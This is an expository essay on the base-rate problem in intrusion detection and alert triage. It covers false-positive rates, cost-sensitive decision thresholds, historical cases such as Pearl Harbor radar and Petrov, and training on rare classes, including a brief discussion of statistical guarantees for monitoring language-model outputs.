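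Cárdenas, Baras and Seamon (2006), in *A Framework for the Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, add that the likelihood of an attack can change while a detector is running, so they compare detectors over a range of base rates. One example is a detector that a Columbia University team entered in DARPA's 1998 evaluation, where the base rate was 6.52 in 100,000. They calculate the setting at which its alarms leave the least uncertainty about whether an attack is under way. At that setting, it detects 67% of attacks and has a false positive rate of 2.76 in 10,000.

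By Bayes' rule, that setting has a precision of 14%. Precision would be 1.6% if attacks were ten times rarer and 61% if they were ten times more common. A tenfold error in estimating the base rate can therefore lead to the wrong conclusion about whether most alarms are false.

Axelsson's own example is less sensitive to how common attacks are. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, attacks would have to be 50 times as common as he assumed for half of the alarms to be true. But he overstates his case when he suggests that intrusions would have to reach "30% or more" to affect the result. If he means 30% of all activity, that is far too high, because 0.1% is enough for a precision of 50%. Even 0.1%, however, would mean 100 intrusions a day at a site with a couple of dozen users, which would be a more serious problem than the false alarms.

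High precision is also a poor goal by itself. Cárdenas and colleagues point out that precision reaches its maximum as the false positive rate goes to zero, even if recall goes to zero too. A detector that reports only the most blatant attack of the year may never raise a false alarm, but it will miss nearly all attacks.

### How few false positives detectors achieve

In 1999, Axelsson doubted that even detectors based on lists of forbidden behaviour could reach a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 while keeping recall at 50% to 70%. A year later he compared that target with published tests. Two detectors that scored unusual behaviour had false positive rates at least ten times too high, but a statistical model of the requests that programs make to the operating system came close to the target, as did the best entry in the DARPA evaluation. He was cautious about the good results because the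 harmless traffic in DARPA's test may have been too similar to the traffic its entrants had trained on. He also insisted that nobody had proved the target unreachable.

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson offered an explanation for the poor results. They asked why machine learning worked well for recommending products, filtering spam and reading printed text, while network operators hardly used it to find intruders and relied mostly on lists of known attacks.

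Part of their answer was that learning programs are better at recognising things similar to their training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from large collections of both spam and ordinary mail, but a detector of novel attacks has only examples of normal activity. Errors in intrusion detection also do more harm. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, whereas each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can do serious damage.

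Network traffic also varies so much, even within a single network, that harmless oddities turn up constantly. When the detector flags one, the analyst learns that the traffic is unusual but not whether it breaks the site's rules or what to do about it. Finally, researchers had few realistic public datasets for testing their ideas, because real traffic contains private information.

Sommer and Paxson still thought machine learning could be useful here, and they advised researchers to aim at one narrow kind of attack and to find out why their detector flags what it does. Their argument rests more on experience than on measurement, and some of it is dated, since today's models learn from far more data. But errors still have serious consequences and harmless traffic still varies widely, and both make Axelsson's target harder to meet.

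Robert Erbacher of the US Army Research Laboratory revisited Axelsson's argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) and found that little had improved. He reported that most detectors that don't rely on known attack patterns still had false positive rates of around 1 in 100, and only rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000. That was at best a tenfold improvement in nearly twenty years, and the volume of data had grown by much more in that time.

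He then worked out how many people it would take to check the alarms:

| Step | Figure |
|---|---|
| Incoming traffic, from a 2011 measurement | 2.5 terabytes a day |
| Packets, at about 871 bytes each | 120 million an hour |
| False alarms, at 0.37% of packets | 443,000 an hour |
| Analysts on duty, at 12 alarms an hour each | 36,900 |
| Total staff, for four shifts | about 148,000 |

The traffic figure came from a study of a university campus, so the estimate is absurd, as Erbacher intends. But it depends heavily on his choice to judge every packet separately, and he acknowledges that judging sessions would be less of a problem. If a session averaged 100 packets and the false positive rate per session were the same, the campus would need about 370 analysts on duty at any time, which is a hundredth of the original estimate but still far too many.

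Erbacher cites a survey of executives at large companies in which 37% reported more than 10,000 security alerts a month, or about 14 an hour. Of those alerts, 52% were false, which is roughly the share of false alarms at which Axelsson expected officers to start ignoring them all. This suggests that working systems are set to raise far fewer alarms than the detectors in research papers.

Some of the apparent progress in research may come from confused measurements. Erbacher found published papers that used "false alarm rate" for at least five different quantities. Henshaw and Karmakar ran 75 scenarios through Wazuh. Depending on the definition, its false alarm rate in that test would be 4% (the share of harmless cases flagged), 6% (the share of alarms that are false), 69% (the share of threats missed), 36% (the average of the first and third) or 73% (their sum). Erbacher also found a review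 that compared detectors on figures calculated with different formulas, apparently by mistake.

He rejects accuracy, the share of all observations classified correctly, for a related reason. On Axelsson's site, a program that never raised an alarm would be 99.998% accurate. Test data can also mislead. In one test set that Erbacher mentions, 40% of the examples were attacks. A detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 100 would have 98% precision on that set, but only 0.2% on Axelsson's site.

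*Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes models built to recognise attackers who misuse the legitimate tools already installed on a computer. The models produced far more false positives than expected, an excess later traced to the base rate. The researchers decided against tightening the models much further because they would rather have analysts sift through false alarms than miss an attack. Erbacher's numbers show how quickly that policy can become unworkable.

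### What an officer can check

Axelsson inferred his 50% limit from studies of operators in power stations, mills and other plants. He had no experiments on security staff to support it. The studies suggested to him that people would stop trusting alarms even before that limit. A later section covers how staff react to repeated false alarms, but the work those alarms create is easy to calculate.

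At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 per event, his site produces about 102 alarms a day, two of them real. Checking them all at Erbacher's pace of 12 an hour would take one person eight and a half hours. That is too much for an officer with other duties, and few firms of two dozen people would hire someone to do it, though a bank might consider the expense small. A detector with a precision of 2% can therefore still be useful, depending on how much work each check takes and how much harm a missed attack would do.

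Alarms that are mostly false still carry a lot of information. An alarm raises the chance that a given event is an intrusion from 0.002% to 2%, a thousand times higher. An officer who dismisses every alarm unread will be right 98% of the time but will miss both of the day's intrusions.

The officer learns very little when no alarm sounds. Axelsson notes that the probability that nothing is wrong is then close to 1, whatever the detector's recall. Because intrusions are rare, it is 99.998% even when the detector is switched off, so a high probability does not show that the detector works.

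### Combining evidence

Axelsson's detector classifies each event from a single observation. Investigators normally collect more than one piece of evidence, which can in principle overcome a very low base rate.

On a site with 100,000 events and two intrusions a day, a detector with 90% recall and a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 raises about 100 false alarms and 1.8 true ones a day, a precision of 1.8%. If the site acts only when two such detectors flag the same event, and their errors are independent, recall falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and the false positive rate falls to 1 in a million. The site then gets one false alarm every ten days, and precision rises to 94%.

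Each detector multiplies the odds of an intrusion by 0.9/0.001, or 900. Two detectors together multiply the odds by 810,000, which more than offsets starting odds of about 1 to 50,000.

The result depends almost entirely on whether the two detectors' false alarms are independent. If the second detector also flags half of the first one's false alarms, 50 false alarms a day remain and precision is 3%. The second detector then multiplies the odds that an alarm is real by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, instead of 900.

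| Share of the first detector's false alarms that the second also flags | False alarms a day | True alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (independent) | 0.1 | 1.62 | 94% |
| 1% | 1 | 1.62 | 62% |
| 10% | 10 | 1.62 | 14% |
| 50% | 50 | 1.62 | 3% |
| 100% | 100 | 1.62 | 1.6% |

For most alarms to be true, the overlap must stay below about 1.6%. With complete overlap, using both detectors is slightly worse than using one, because the second removes some true alarms and no false ones.

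Two detectors are likely to share many false alarms if they learn what is normal from the same records. An employee who travels abroad signs in from a new address, in a new country and at an odd hour. Three detectors that each watch one of these properties will all raise an alarm because of the same trip, so their alarms are not three separate pieces of evidence. Medical tests have the same weakness. A second positive result from an independent test would raise the chance that Axelsson's patient is ill from 1% to almost 50%. But if something harmless in the patient's blood caused the first result, repeating the same test will probably produce another false positive.

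So the objection to Axelsson is correct that his numbers allow a precise detector of rare attacks, provided its designer can find a second source of evidence whose false alarms have different causes. That is much harder than adding another detector to the same log, and requiring both detectors to agree raises the share of missed intrusions from 10% to 19%. An operator who worries more about missed intrusions than false alarms could act when either detector raises an alarm. Recall would then be 99% if the detectors' errors are independent, but precision would be about 1%.

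### A guaranteed false positive rate

Recent statistical methods can guarantee that a monitor's false positive rate stays below a chosen limit. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) apply these methods to language models in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*. Their monitor checks an answer as the model writes it and is designed to stop the model as soon as something goes wrong.

A second model, the verifier, scores the text at each step for how likely it is to be safe. The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold. (A low score is the suspicious one here, unlike an anomaly score.) To choose the threshold, Schirmer and colleagues take examples that already have labels and look for the highest threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit. If the monitor wrongly flags k of n safe examples, the condition for a limit ε is

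(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

With 999 safe examples and a limit of 5%, the monitor may flag at most 49 of them. The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of examples, as long as the examples come from the same distribution as the answers the monitor will check in use. A stricter version uses a confidence bound so that the limit holds for all but a small, preset fraction of such sets.

In the main experiment, two language models solved mathematical problems, and an answer counted as "unsafe" if the final result was wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 90% of the problems right and Mistral-7B only 26%. The monitor stayed within its limits with both models. On Mistral's answers, at a limit of around 30%, it caught more than 90% of the wrong ones. That share fell to about 50% when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with Mistral's own confidence in each word, which requires no extra computation.

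They also compared their single threshold with e-valuator, a more complex method that estimates separate score distributions for each step. The e-valuator monitors caught more wrong answers but took longer than the single threshold, which usually raised its alarm about halfway through. One version of e-valuator exceeded the limit on Mistral's answers at the two strictest settings.

Two further tests used harmful text instead of wrong answers. False alarms again stayed within the limit, but recall depended on the verifier. Recall was close to 100% on a dataset the verifier had been specially trained for, but stayed below 80% on conversations in which people had tried to provoke a model into harmful replies.

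The guarantee limits the share of safe answers that raise an alarm. The study does not measure precision, the share of alarms that are true, which also depends on how many answers are unsafe. Suppose that the monitor catches 90% of unsafe answers and just meets the guarantee, with a false positive rate of 30%. For a model that is wrong as often as Mistral, 90% of alarms would be true. For one that is wrong as rarely as Claude Haiku 4.5, 25% would be true. If only 1 answer in 1,000 were unsafe, 0.3% would be true.

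Schirmer and colleagues also show how to guarantee a limit on missed detections instead. That doesn't guarantee precision either, and when they set the limit low, the false positive rate was high. Low precision may be acceptable if the monitor's alarms only send the text to a stronger, more expensive verifier, which is one of the uses they suggest.

A stricter limit is possible in principle, but it requires many examples. Even if the monitor flags none of the n safe examples, the condition requires 1/(n + 1) to be no greater than ε. Guaranteeing Axelsson's 1 in 100,000 would mean collecting and labeling at least 99,999 safe examples, and the monitor would have to flag none of them.

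## Why the likeliest explanation can be the wrong one to act on

Most alarms for rare events are false, so the most likely explanation for almost any alarm is harmless. An analyst who always accepts that explanation will usually be right about what happened. But whether to close the alarm also depends on the consequences of dismissing a real event and of investigating a false alarm.

### One alarm, three explanations

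Suppose a monitor reports unusual traffic from a company's server. From past cases, the analyst estimates a 90% chance of a routine change to the server, a 9% chance of a faulty sensor and a 1% chance of an attack. Investigating costs 100, mostly in staff time. An attack that nobody investigates costs 100,000, and the other two explanations are harmless. For now, assume that an investigation always stops an attack before it does damage.

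expected cost of closing the alarm = 0.90 × 0 + 0.09 × 0 + 0.01 × 100,000 = 1,000

expected cost of investigating = 100

Investigating costs a tenth of the average loss from ignoring the alarm, even though an attack is the least likely of the three explanations. Over 100 such alarms, the company would spend 10,000 on investigations and avoid an average loss of 100,000, although 99 of the investigations would probably find nothing. Checking is therefore the right decision even if the analyst is 90% sure that the cause is a routine change.

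The general rule is to investigate when

probability of the threat × avoidable loss > cost of looking

The *avoidable loss* is the part of the harm that an investigation can still prevent. If the attacker has already copied the customer records and an investigation would save only 5,000, the left-hand side falls to 50 and closing the alarm is cheaper.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives a more general threshold. Let I(H) and I(T) be the costs of investigating a harmless event and a threat, and C(H) and C(T) the costs of closing them. Investigating is then the cheaper choice when the probability of a threat is above

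[I(H) − C(H)] / [I(H) − C(H) + C(T) − I(T)]

In the example, this is (100 − 0) / (100 − 0 + 100,000 − 100), or 0.1%. The simpler rule also gives 0.1% (100/100,000), and the two results are always equal when the loss from looking is the same whether or not the threat is real.

Elkan illustrates the idea with a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank because it may prevent further fraud, and refusing an honest one costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of it. The threshold then depends on the size of the payment:

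| Payment | Refuse if the probability of fraud is above |
|---|---|
| $10 | 40% |
| $100 | 15% |
| $1,000 | 3.8% |
| $10,000 | 2.1% |

The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment that is 96% likely to be honest. Standard software would approve it unless someone changed the settings, because the default threshold for a two-class classifier is 50%. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a guide to the popular machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes this default as most likely not optimal. A 50% threshold is right only when both mistakes are equally expensive.

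These rules need a true probability, and an anomaly score is not one. A classifier's probabilities can also be far too high if threats were more common in its training data than in use. Elkan shows how to correct for this when only the base rate has changed. For example, if half of the training examples were threats and the classifier gives an alarm a 50% chance of being real, the corrected probability on a network where 1 observation in 1,000 is a threat is 0.1%.

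### Two investigations a day

So far the analyst has had time for every alarm worth investigating. Suppose instead that six alarms arrive in a day and the analyst has time to investigate only two.

| Alarm | Probability of an attack | Avoidable loss | Expected loss if closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known malware on a spare laptop | 60% | 500 | 300 |
| Advertising software on a desktop | 40% | 1,000 | 400 |
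| Password guessing on a guest account | 20% | 4,000 | 800 |
| Odd sign-in by a payroll clerk | 5% | 60,000 | 3,000 |
| New administrator account on the main server | 2% | 400,000 | 8,000 |
| Unusual server traffic (the first example) | 1% | 100,000 | 1,000 |

An analyst who ranks by probability will investigate the first two alarms and prevent an expected loss of 700. If she ranks by expected loss instead, she will investigate two different alarms, the administrator account and the payroll clerk, and prevent an expected loss of 11,000.

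The server traffic from the first example ranks third by expected loss, so nobody investigates it, although the expected benefit is ten times the direct cost. When the analyst's time is limited, the full cost also includes the loss the analyst could have prevented elsewhere. Closing the alarm is the right decision that day, but recording it as harmless would be a mistake, because nobody has checked. If some investigations take longer than others, the analyst should rank alarms by expected loss prevented per hour.

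The analyst who ranks by probability finds one real attack a day on average, a precision of 50%, while the analyst who ranks by expected loss finds one about every two weeks, a precision of 3.5%. A manager who judges analysts by how often they find something will therefore reward ranking by probability, even though it is the worse method.

Research on alert triage also often measures the wrong thing. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) defines the goal of triage as covering as much expected threat as possible within the analysts' time. Because of the datasets available, most of the studies it covers instead report how well a program separates threats from harmless alerts.

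Ghifiardi and Rachman (2026) take limited capacity into account in *Constraint-Aware Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning and Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Security Operations*. They tested three methods on 74,909 alerts that analysts at an Indonesian telecommunications company had already judged. The alerts fell into 503 patterns, and each method selected the 32 it ranked highest. The strictest requirement was that at most 10% of the selected alerts be harmless. All three methods met it, but two, an isolation method and a reconstruction method, selected none of the same patterns. Two teams could therefore have equally good precision and look at entirely different threats.

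The results may not carry over to other companies. About half of the alerts were real threats, and one input, the category that the security platform had already assigned, predicted the analysts' verdicts almost perfectly on its own (an AUC of 0.995). Some of the preprint's tables are also inconsistent with one another. Even if the results did carry over, a 10% limit on harmless alerts would rule out the better ranking in the six-alarm example. Ghifiardi and Rachman recognise this problem and recommend accepting lower precision when a missed incident is far worse than a wasted hour.

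### Ranking alerts by rarity

Security teams seldom have estimates of probability and loss for each alert, so many triage systems rank alerts by something easier to count. An early example is NoDoze (Hassan, Guo and colleagues, 2019), which ranks alerts by how unusual the chain of events around each one is.

A simulated attack demonstrates this. A receptionist looking for a PDF reader downloads ransomware, which connects to other computers in the company. The receptionist's PC slows down, so a support technician runs a diagnostic tool on it, and the tool also connects to another machine. The company's detector raises an alert for each connection, and the alerts look much the same.

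NoDoze traces what led to each connection and what followed from it. It then estimates the probability of every step from records of the company's past activity:

probability of a step = times this program did this to this target / times it did this to any target

The program multiplies the probabilities along the chain and subtracts the result from 1 to get the anomaly score. It also applies weights for how often each program normally sends or receives data, and corrects for the length of the chain. Without these adjustments, three steps with a probability of 0.9 each give a score of 1 − 0.729, or about 0.27. If one step has a probability of 0.01 instead, the score is about 0.99. The diagnostic tool's chain consists of common commands. In the ransomware's chain, the print service starts a program that reads and writes many files, which had never happened in the company before, so the ransomware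 alert ranks much higher.

The researchers tested NoDoze on 191 computers at NEC Labs America over five days. A commercial detector raised 364 alerts, of which 50 came from simulated attacks and 314 were false. At a threshold low enough to keep all 50 attack alerts, NoDoze discarded 84% of the false ones. At 20 minutes per alert, that would save about 90 hours of work.

This is a good result, but Hassan and colleagues chose the threshold using the same attacks they used to measure it, and a new attack could fall below it. About half of the remaining alerts were real, mainly because the researchers had launched so many attacks. If only one of a day's 100 alerts were a real attack, the same error rates would leave about 16 false alerts alongside the real one. Speed may also be a problem on larger networks, since methods of this type can spend more than a minute on a single alert (Oliver, Batta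 and colleagues, *Carbon Filter*, 2024).

NoDoze assumes every attack involves at least one unusual event, so attacks that use only steps that are normal in the company are outside its scope. Its scores also don't account for the damage an attack could do. Ransomware that produced the same chain of events would score about as high on a spare laptop as on the payroll computer.

Microsoft's newer system also starts from rarity but doesn't rely on it alone. *Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) describes the program that ranks incidents in Microsoft Defender, a security product. The program breaks each incident into components, such as the detector that raised the alert, the attack technique and any important computers involved. A component counts for more if it is rare across Microsoft's customers, and each repetition adds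 less. Security researchers can then multiply the component's weight by anything from 0.1 to 2.

Freitas and colleagues make these adjustments because "rarity alone does not imply urgency". The adjustments mostly reduce the weight of rare components that come from noisy detection rules. To test the system, experts chose the most urgent incidents in the queues of 1,000 organisations without seeing any program's ranking.

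| How the queue is ordered | Share of the top ten that the experts also chose |
|---|---|
| At random | 9.5% |
| By time | 13.7% |
| By number of alerts | 46.7% |
| By severity label | 52.1% |
| By rarity of components | 78.6% |
| By rarity, with researchers' adjustments | 90.3% |
| Full system | 92.8% |

In this test, rarity is much more useful than the severity label, and combining it with knowledge about what matters improves the results further. But Microsoft evaluated its own product, and it measured agreement with experts rather than harm prevented. If the experts hold the same assumptions as the people who set the weights, they would also make the same mistakes.

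Until the next daily training run, the system ignores any component it has never seen, so that meaningless new labels can't push an incident up the queue. This safeguard also makes the rarest events easier to miss, because evidence of something completely new adds nothing to the score for up to a day.

### Explaining away

An analyst who finds a harmless cause for an alarm will usually close the alarm. Finding that cause makes a threat less likely, an effect statisticians call *explaining away*, but it may not rule the threat out.

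Suppose that on any given day a server has a 9% chance of a routine change, a 0.9% chance of a sensor fault and a 0.1% chance of an attack. These events are independent and each always sets off the alarm, so the alarm sounds on 9.9% of days. On those days, the probabilities of the three causes are about 91%, 9% and 1%, nearly the same as in the first example. They add up to slightly more than 100% because two causes can occur on the same day.

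The analyst then calls the engineers, who confirm that they changed the server that morning. The change fully explains the alarm, so the alarm is no longer evidence of an attack. The probability of an attack falls from 1% back to 0.1%, its level before the alarm. The expected loss falls from about 1,000 to 100, which equals the cost of investigating, so it now makes little difference whether the analyst looks further.

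The calculation depends on the analyst having confirmed the change. Remembering that changes are common doesn't lower the probability further, because the 1% already accounts for that.

It also depends on the causes being independent. An attacker may wait until engineers are working on the server, when odd traffic will surprise nobody, or their work may open a security hole. If attacks are five times as likely on such days, the probability of an attack after the telephone call is 0.5% and the expected loss is 500, so investigating is worthwhile again.

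Confirming one explanation rules out another only if the two can't both be true. A single aircraft can't be both American and Japanese, but American and Japanese aircraft can be in the air at the same time.

### The radar report at Opana Point

On the morning of 7 December 1941, two US Army privates, Joseph Lockard and George Elliott, were operating a mobile radar at Opana Point in the north of Oahu, Hawaii. At 7:02 they detected a very large group of aircraft more than 130 miles away. They reported it to the information centre at Fort Shafter, where Lieutenant Kermit Tyler told Lockard not to worry about it. The aircraft were the first wave of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor.

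Tyler had a reasonable explanation. A flight of American B-17 bombers was due from the mainland that morning, and he had heard a Honolulu radio station playing music through the night, which he took as a sign that it was guiding them in. A serious report also seemed unlikely. The National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler* says that the radar stations were supposed to shut down at 7:00, so the crew at the centre expected no calls during the last hour of the shift. According to the National Park Service's *Opana Mobile Radar Site*, Tyler was new to the post, and the staff who plotted aircraft positions had just left.

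The attack caused more than 2,400 casualties and destroyed or badly damaged 188 aircraft and eight battleships, according to DocsTeach's *Radar Plot from Station Opana Pearl Harbor Hawaii*. Tyler couldn't have known those figures, and they overstate the avoidable loss, because a warning might have reduced the damage but would not have prevented the attack. The call came at about 7:15 and the bombing began at 7:55, which left about 40 minutes to get fighters into the air and crews to their guns.

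Even so, checking was the better choice under the rule. Tyler knew that the harbour was a major naval base, and with Lockard on the telephone, asking how many aircraft there were would have taken almost no time or effort. Lockard had never seen so many on his screen, and the number was far too large for the expected bombers. Accounts differ on how clearly the privates conveyed this. In one, they failed to make the formation's size clear, while the switchboard operator recalled telling Tyler how urgent Lockard sounded.

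Tyler's belief that the aircraft were probably B-17s was reasonable given what he knew, but he was wrong to act on it without confirming it. The B-17s were on their way and arrived during the attack, so even proof that they were nearby would not have ruled out Japanese aircraft. A naval inquiry later cleared Tyler because he had been on duty with little or no training, no supervision and no staff. An officer with a written procedure for unidentified aircraft wouldn't have had to work out for himself how to handle them.

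### A missile warning in 1983

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces, was on duty at a command centre for early-warning satellites. The system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. He was right, and investigators later blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

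Petrov didn't know about the clouds. In later interviews he gave other reasons for doubting the alarm, including that he expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and that the satellite system was new and he didn't fully trust it. Ground radar had detected no missiles, but this was weak evidence in the first minutes, when real missiles would still have been out of range. He said he had thought the odds of a real attack were about even.

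Even if the probability of an attack was near 50%, the Opana case doesn't show that he should have reported one, because a false alarm could have done far more harm. At Opana it would have meant a telephone call, or at worst a few fighters in the air for no reason. Falsely reporting an attack to the Soviet leadership during a tense period of the Cold War could have contributed to a nuclear war.

Let A be the loss that a correct warning would avoid and B the expected harm from a false one. Elkan's threshold for reporting an attack is then

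B / (A + B)

If a false warning would do nine times as much harm as a correct one would prevent, Petrov should report an attack only if he is more than 90% sure. A correct warning would give the leadership a few more minutes to shelter or retaliate, but it couldn't stop the missiles, and five missiles would have left most of the Soviet arsenal intact to retaliate later. It would therefore prevent fairly little harm, unless the missiles were aimed at the leaders themselves. The harm from a false warning is harder to estimate, because Petrov didn't control any missiles and his superiors might well have waited for the radar.

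Petrov's decision was therefore reasonable, even though he might have been wrong. If the missiles had been real, the same reasoning on the same evidence would have looked like Tyler's. The outcomes don't prove that Petrov judged the odds correctly or that Tyler judged them badly at Pearl Harbor. The stronger criticism of Tyler is that he skipped a check that would have taken little effort. Checking further before reporting an attack was the safer course for Petrov too, and when the stakes are high, the first step should be to look for more evidence.

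### Guessed losses and imagined catastrophes

An obvious objection is that the losses are guesses. Nobody knows that an attack on the server would cost 100,000 rather than 30,000 or a million. The probabilities are often just as uncertain, especially for new kinds of attack. *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) observes that there is little evidence for validating a detector against these attacks.

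Many decisions don't need a precise figure, though. In the first example, investigating is the better choice as long as the loss is above 10,000, so the estimate could be ten times too high without changing the answer. That margin also has to cover errors in the probability. If the true figures were 0.25% and 25,000, each four times lower than the estimate, the expected loss would be 62.50 and the analyst should close the alarm. Near the break-even point, the analyst can't decide from the numbers alone.

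Leaving losses out still involves guessing at them, and the guesses are usually worse than explicit estimates. Ranking threats by probability means assuming that they would all do the same damage, and using a 50% threshold means assuming that a missed attack does no more harm than an unnecessary check. Learning from analysts' past decisions, which *CORTEX* (2025) describes as the classical approach to automating triage, copies those analysts' assumptions about losses, along with their mistakes.

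The second objection, which is harder to answer, is that the rule justifies investigating anything if the imagined loss is large enough. With a possible loss of 10 billion, an investigation that costs 100 is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 100 million. Philosophers call an extreme version of this *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades someone to hand over a wallet by promising an astronomically large reward.

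Past data can't rule out such a small probability. If the last 10,000 alarms of some type were all harmless, the share of threats is probably below about 0.03%, but 0.03% of a 10 billion loss is still 3 million. If the company receives 100,000 such alarms a year, investigating them all would cost 10 million a year and catch one catastrophe every thousand years, so nobody would ever find out whether the estimate was right.

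Counting only avoidable losses removes some of these cases. If checking an alarm couldn't prevent a catastrophe, that catastrophe is no reason to check it. Limited capacity removes others, because analysts can't check every alarm and have to rank them. If every alarm on a network could in theory be the start of the same 10 billion disaster, the loss is the same for all of them and the ranking depends on probability again. An alarm then moves up the queue only if evidence makes it more likely than the others to be the start of that disaster.

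A team can also limit how far any one judgement can move an alarm, as Microsoft does by capping its researchers' adjustments at a factor of two. But a cap limits a justified warning of catastrophe as much as an imaginary one. Someone still has to decide which disasters are plausible enough to count, because the expected-loss rule doesn't specify this.

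## How training makes models neglect rare cases

Like an analyst who ranks alarms by probability, a classifier can put unlikely threats last, however much damage they could do. This can happen because training usually minimises the average error over all examples, and most examples are harmless. The classifier may also have learned very little about rare threats, especially if someone removed them from the training data as noise.

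### A class the model never names

Suppose a classifier sorts log records into attacks and harmless records, and attacks make up 0.1% of the data. One record has features that are 50 times as common among attacks as among harmless records. By Bayes' rule,

odds of an attack = (0.001 / 0.999) × 50 = 0.05

which is a probability of about 4.8%. That figure is correct, but a program that outputs the likeliest class will answer "harmless". It will do so for every record unless the evidence favours an attack by more than 999 to 1. If no record has evidence that strong, the program never reports an attack and is still right 99.9% of the time.

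A model learns the class frequencies during training. A neural network computes a score for each class, called a *logit*, and converts the logits into probabilities. Training adjusts the network to give the correct labels a high probability on average. If the network couldn't tell the two classes apart at all, the best output would be a 0.1% chance of attack for every record. When there is evidence to separate them, the ideal output combines that evidence with the 0.1% base rate.

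### What logit adjustment changes

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, take the class frequencies out again:

adjusted logit = logit − τ × ln(class frequency)

With τ = 1, this adds 6.9 to the logit for an attack and almost nothing to the other logit. That leaves only the 50 to 1 evidence for an attack, so the program reports one.

The adjustment is meant to minimize the *balanced error*, which is the average of the classes' error rates. A program that always answers "harmless" has a balanced error of 50%, because it is wrong about every attack. If the network's probabilities are correct, logit adjustment with τ = 1 achieves the lowest possible balanced error.

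This also causes more false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million records are attacks, and the only evidence about each record is a single score. The scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0 for harmless records and on 3 for attacks.

| τ | Evidence needed for an alarm | Attacks caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no adjustment) | 999 to 1 | 211 | 72 | 75% |
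| 0.5 | 32 to 1 | 636 | 4,000 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 to 1 | 933 | 66,700 | 1.4% |

Full adjustment catches more than four times as many attacks but raises over 900 times as many false alarms. It is equivalent to raising an alarm whenever the probability of an attack is above 0.1%. By Elkan's rule, that is the right threshold if a missed attack costs 999 times as much as a false alarm. The server example in the previous section has a similar ratio of 1,000.

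But the method bases this ratio on how rare attacks are, not on how much damage they do. If attacks became ten times rarer, balanced error would give each one ten times the weight, even though each would do the same damage. Menon and colleagues point out that the adjustment could include explicit weights for the harm each kind of error does, but they leave that to later work.

The network's probabilities also have to be accurate before the adjustment, and often they aren't. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) describes this as unattainable in practice. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) recommends using the class frequencies implied by the network's own predictions instead of the frequencies in the training data. For example, if the network gives attacks an average probability of 0.01% when their true share is 0.1%, the usual correction is ten times too small.

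An older remedy is to weight the training examples so that one attack counts as much as 999 harmless records. Menon and colleagues explain that this has little effect on a network that can fit all its training examples perfectly, because the loss (the error that training minimises) is then zero on every example, and multiplying zero by 999 changes nothing. They instead propose a version of logit adjustment for use during training, which requires a wider gap between the scores when the correct class is rare and the competing class is common.

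### Too few examples to learn from

Adjusting the logits can't help much if the network never learned what an attack looks like. If 0.1% of records are attacks, a training set of 10,000 records contains about ten. Networks learn from small batches of examples, and a batch of 256 random records has a 77% chance of containing no attacks, in which case every record in it pushes the attack score down.

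Missing every attack lowers accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points. Recall would reveal the failure, but a test set of the same size also contains only about ten attacks, too few to measure recall well. A measured recall of 50% would have a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so an engineer couldn't tell whether a change that catches one more attack is a real improvement.

### The curse of rarity

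Liu and Feng (2022) argue in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* that rarity also makes training itself unreliable. Drivers in the United States crash about twice per million miles, so almost all driving data show uneventful trips. It is therefore unclear how well such data can estimate the *gradient*, the direction in which training should change the network's parameters.

Liu and Feng divide the data into normal events and critical ones, such as crashes and near misses, and assume that normal events contribute nothing to the gradient on average. A single normal event still pushes the parameters one way or another, but these pushes cancel out, so replacing them with zero removes noise without changing the average gradient. They also assume that the squared contributions of normal and critical events have the same average size. Under these assumptions, the replacement divides the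 variance of the gradient estimate by at least 1/ρ, where ρ is the share of critical events. If one event in a million is critical, the variance falls by a factor of at least a million.

Suppose one event in 1,000 is critical and always contributes +1 to the gradient for some parameter, while each normal event contributes +1 or −1 at random. The true gradient is 0.001, but individual contributions have a standard deviation of about 1. It therefore takes about a million events for the standard error of the average to fall to 0.001. If normal events contributed nothing, about 1,000 events would be enough. If critical events were ten times rarer, the first number would rise a hundredfold and the second tenfold.

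The algebra is right, but the two assumptions are unlikely to hold at the same time. The normal contributions cancel out once the network has learned to handle normal driving, but by then each contribution should also be small. As Liu and Feng acknowledge, the assumption of equal size is most plausible at the start of training, when the network still has a lot to learn from ordinary driving. If normal events contributed ±0.01 instead of ±1, setting them to zero would reduce the variance by only 9%. The remaining problem would be the small number of critical events. The argument is more convincing for programs that learn by trial and error, because contributions from ordinary trips can stay noisy throughout training.

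Ignoring normal events during training can also do harm, because their contributions to the gradient may stop cancelling out as the parameters change. A self-driving car trained only on near-crashes might start braking for every shadow, and only examples of ordinary driving would correct this.

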